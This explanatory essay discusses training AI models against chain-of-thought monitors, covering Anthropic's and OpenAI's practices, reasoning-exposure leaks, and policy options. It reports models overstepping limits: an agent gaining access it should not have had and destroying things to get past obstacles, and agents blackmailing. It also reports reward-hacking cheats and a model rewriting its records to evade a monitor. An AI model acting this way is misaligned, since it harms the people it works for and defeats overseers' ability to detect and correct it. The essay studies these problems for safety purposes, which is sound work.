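Fixing the loopholes that a monitor finds still puts some pressure on the monitor. If developers fix only the loopholes found by monitoring a model's reasoning, models may drift toward ones the monitor can't find. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in its 2025 paper on the coding agent, as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, but had seen no evidence of it. If a monitor finds 90 of 100 loopholes and the developer closes them, the monitor misses all ten that remain. That is still better than penalizing the model when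 the monitor flags it, which leaves all 100 open to a model that hides its plans.

Anthropic described a more formal way to limit this pressure in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. The company keeps three sets of data apart. Audits and the monitoring of models during training and deployment form an outer layer, which it doesn't train against or use to compare fixes. When this layer reveals a problem, researchers build a small fixed test that recreates it and try out fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the outer layer nor the test.

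The method is slow. Fixes for blackmail by AI agents took several months and used data very unlike the test that had revealed it. Anthropic chose not to correct some behavior, such as whistleblowing, because it hadn't done enough work to understand the cause. In early internal use, Mythos Preview gained access it shouldn't have and destroyed things to get around obstacles, so Anthropic added training environments that penalize this. These environments give no reward for finishing the task, so a model gains nothing there from doing the same thing covertly.

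Anthropic also tested how well its training monitor detects disguised cheats. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic cheats. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the records of those it caught to make them harder to detect. With one attempt, the detection rate fell by between 1% and 60%, but every cheat was still flagged often enough to count as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats dropped below that threshold. Anthropic called the longer test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor, but the result is a fair indication of what could happen if it did.

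Discarding flagged attempts may not stop a model from learning to cheat. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model trained on the outputs of a cheating model still learned to cheat, even though the researchers had filtered out the cheating. The essay's preferred alternative is to have a language model describe the misconduct in general terms, turn the description into a principle, and train the policy to follow it.

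Another option, inoculation prompting, needs no monitor. The training prompt explicitly permits or requests the bad behavior, so the model learns to associate it with the request instead of learning to do it without being asked. Inoculation prompting can interfere with monitoring, though. Anthropic's monitor missed one cheat because an inoculation prompt had described it as allowed.

### How strict should the rule be?

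In 2025, OpenAI recommended against applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to the reasoning of frontier models until researchers understand it better. It argued that a small gain in capability isn't worth losing an effective way to oversee a model. Early in training, the penalty had made the agent more capable without increasing cheating. But a developer outside an experiment has no exact measure of cheating, so it wouldn't know when to stop.

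Mowshowitz proposes a stricter rule, that a developer may train on a model's final output but never on how the model reached it or on the technique used to examine that process. He counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model, including repairs to training environments, as optimization pressure. In practice he treats this pressure as a limited resource to use carefully, which leaves room for some repairs.

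Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it is probably better not to optimize reasoning, but warned that this is not a cure-all, because a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning. According to the essay, alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to penalizing bad outputs, since this also rewards bad behavior that looks good. He would rather learn to write goals directly into a model's internals, which the essay describes as intractable.

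Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, instead objects to grading reasoning and results together, which creates the conflicting rewards described earlier. He thinks grading reasoning alone is fairly safe but unlikely to produce the most capable models. Grading results alone leads to plenty of cheating, but the cheating is visible in the chain of thought.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for more training against monitors. All current alignment training already optimizes an imperfect stand-in for good behavior, such as a judge's rating, and according to the essay, the results have been fairly good so far. Honest behavior might be the easiest way to satisfy several strong monitors that fail in different ways. The essay cites Anthropic's backdoor experiment and the lie-detector experiments that made some models honest. It favors training away cheating and careless work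 more than scheming, and argues that a model caught scheming probably shouldn't be deployed at all.

The replies mostly concerned held-out tests. One commenter agreed that there is no deep reason to train on behavior but not on reasoning, because good behavior in training is itself only a stand-in for good behavior when the stakes are high. But developers still need a test that they never train on, or on anything like it, and the commenter thought the chain of thought was the best candidate. Another argued that without such a test, nobody can support the claim that training made good behavior more likely than hidden misconduct. This commenter also worried that developers, while fixing everyday product problems, would gradually destroy the evidence they need to catch real scheming.

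The essay's author replied that held-out tests might be less essential here than elsewhere in machine learning. Parents don't usually avoid teaching children how to behave just to test them later, though the author admitted the analogy wasn't clean. It might also be worth accepting tests that are more correlated with the training if that allows much better training.

The two-monitor example supports part of each view. Adding an independent monitor to the training cut cheating from 17% to 4%. But with both monitors used in training, the developer couldn't have told whether cheating had fallen to 4% or only to 14%, as it did with correlated monitors. A developer with three nearly independent monitors could train against two and hold out the third, but few developers are likely to have three, since so many monitors read the same text.

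### What developers have said and done

OpenAI and Anthropic both state policies close to OpenAI's 2025 recommendation. OpenAI says it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models, although commenters on the essay pointed out that deliberative alignment trains models on examples of reasoning about safety rules. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its Claude Opus 4.5 report in December to clarify that, as before, it had not trained on the model's chain of thought.

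In its April 2026 update, Anthropic repeated that it doesn't train against monitors of reasoning or internal activations, with two exceptions. Filters that could see reasoning had screened some of the data from earlier models, and the grading error described earlier had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes. According to Redwood Research, an earlier error had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, near the end of its training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to grading, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

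Anthropic published new estimates in August 2026, which thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The new figures count only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the one for Mythos Preview is below 8%. Anthropic said it had believed almost all such leaks were fixed, but then found more. In April, it didn't know whether the exposure had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, on Mowshowitz's reading, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability in SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing.

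Simple checks could have found the larger error. Redwood suggested reading 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a sample of that size has a 99.98% chance of including at least one such episode. The same sample would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing the smaller error in Opus 4.6. To find rare leaks, Redwood proposed changing only the reasoning in many recorded attempts and checking whether the reward changes. It estimated that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

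In its article on Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of grading reasoning during training. OpenAI later built a system to scan its training runs for graded reasoning and found that it had accidentally graded some too. In its review, Redwood warned against focusing too much on direct training against reasoning. New models often learn from the outputs of older ones and may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor, and training pressure on models' outputs can also affect their reasoning. Either could matter more than the small share of episodes in which OpenAI graded reasoning.

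### When holding back costs a developer ground

Mowshowitz lists three commercial incentives that work against restraint: penalizing bad thoughts makes a model look better aligned, shorter reasoning costs less, and users like to read the reasoning, which tempts developers to make it presentable. For the last problem, he suggests a quick hidden check of whether the reasoning is fit to show, with users seeing a summary if it isn't. He also thinks that companies underestimate how much customers would pay for reliability, and that much of the extra cost would therefore be worth paying even out of self-interest.

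If training against a monitor isn't worth it, developers have a coordination problem. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each may fear losing to rivals that don't. The paper is mainly about a shift to models that no longer reason in human language, but training against monitors could create the same problem. The researchers consider voluntary agreements, domestic rules and international agreements, and say the choice depends on the monitorability tax, defined as the developer's overall cost compared with the benefit to society.

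Suppose two developers each choose whether to keep their system's reasoning readable. Each one that does so reduces accidents and damage to trust, a benefit worth 1.5 to itself, 1.5 to its rival and 4 to the public. If keeping the reasoning readable costs a developer 1, it will do so voluntarily. If the cost is 2, each developer does better by dropping readability whatever the other does, but both would gain from an agreement to keep it. If the cost is 5, neither would sign such an agreement, but a law requiring readability would still bring more total benefit than cost. A national law might leave the same problem between countries, which is the argument for an international agreement.

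Any agreement needs a way to check compliance, and a promise about training is harder to check than one about a model's architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI both took months or longer to find violations of their own policies in their own code. An outside inspector would need access to the reward code and training records, and could then run Redwood's test, which involves changing the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

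Delaney and colleagues recommend three steps however large the tax turns out to be. Developers should publish monitorability results for each model, and governments should start building the means to verify compliance before they need them. Researchers outside the companies should look for ways to monitor and control models that don't reason in readable text, in case efforts to preserve readable reasoning fail.
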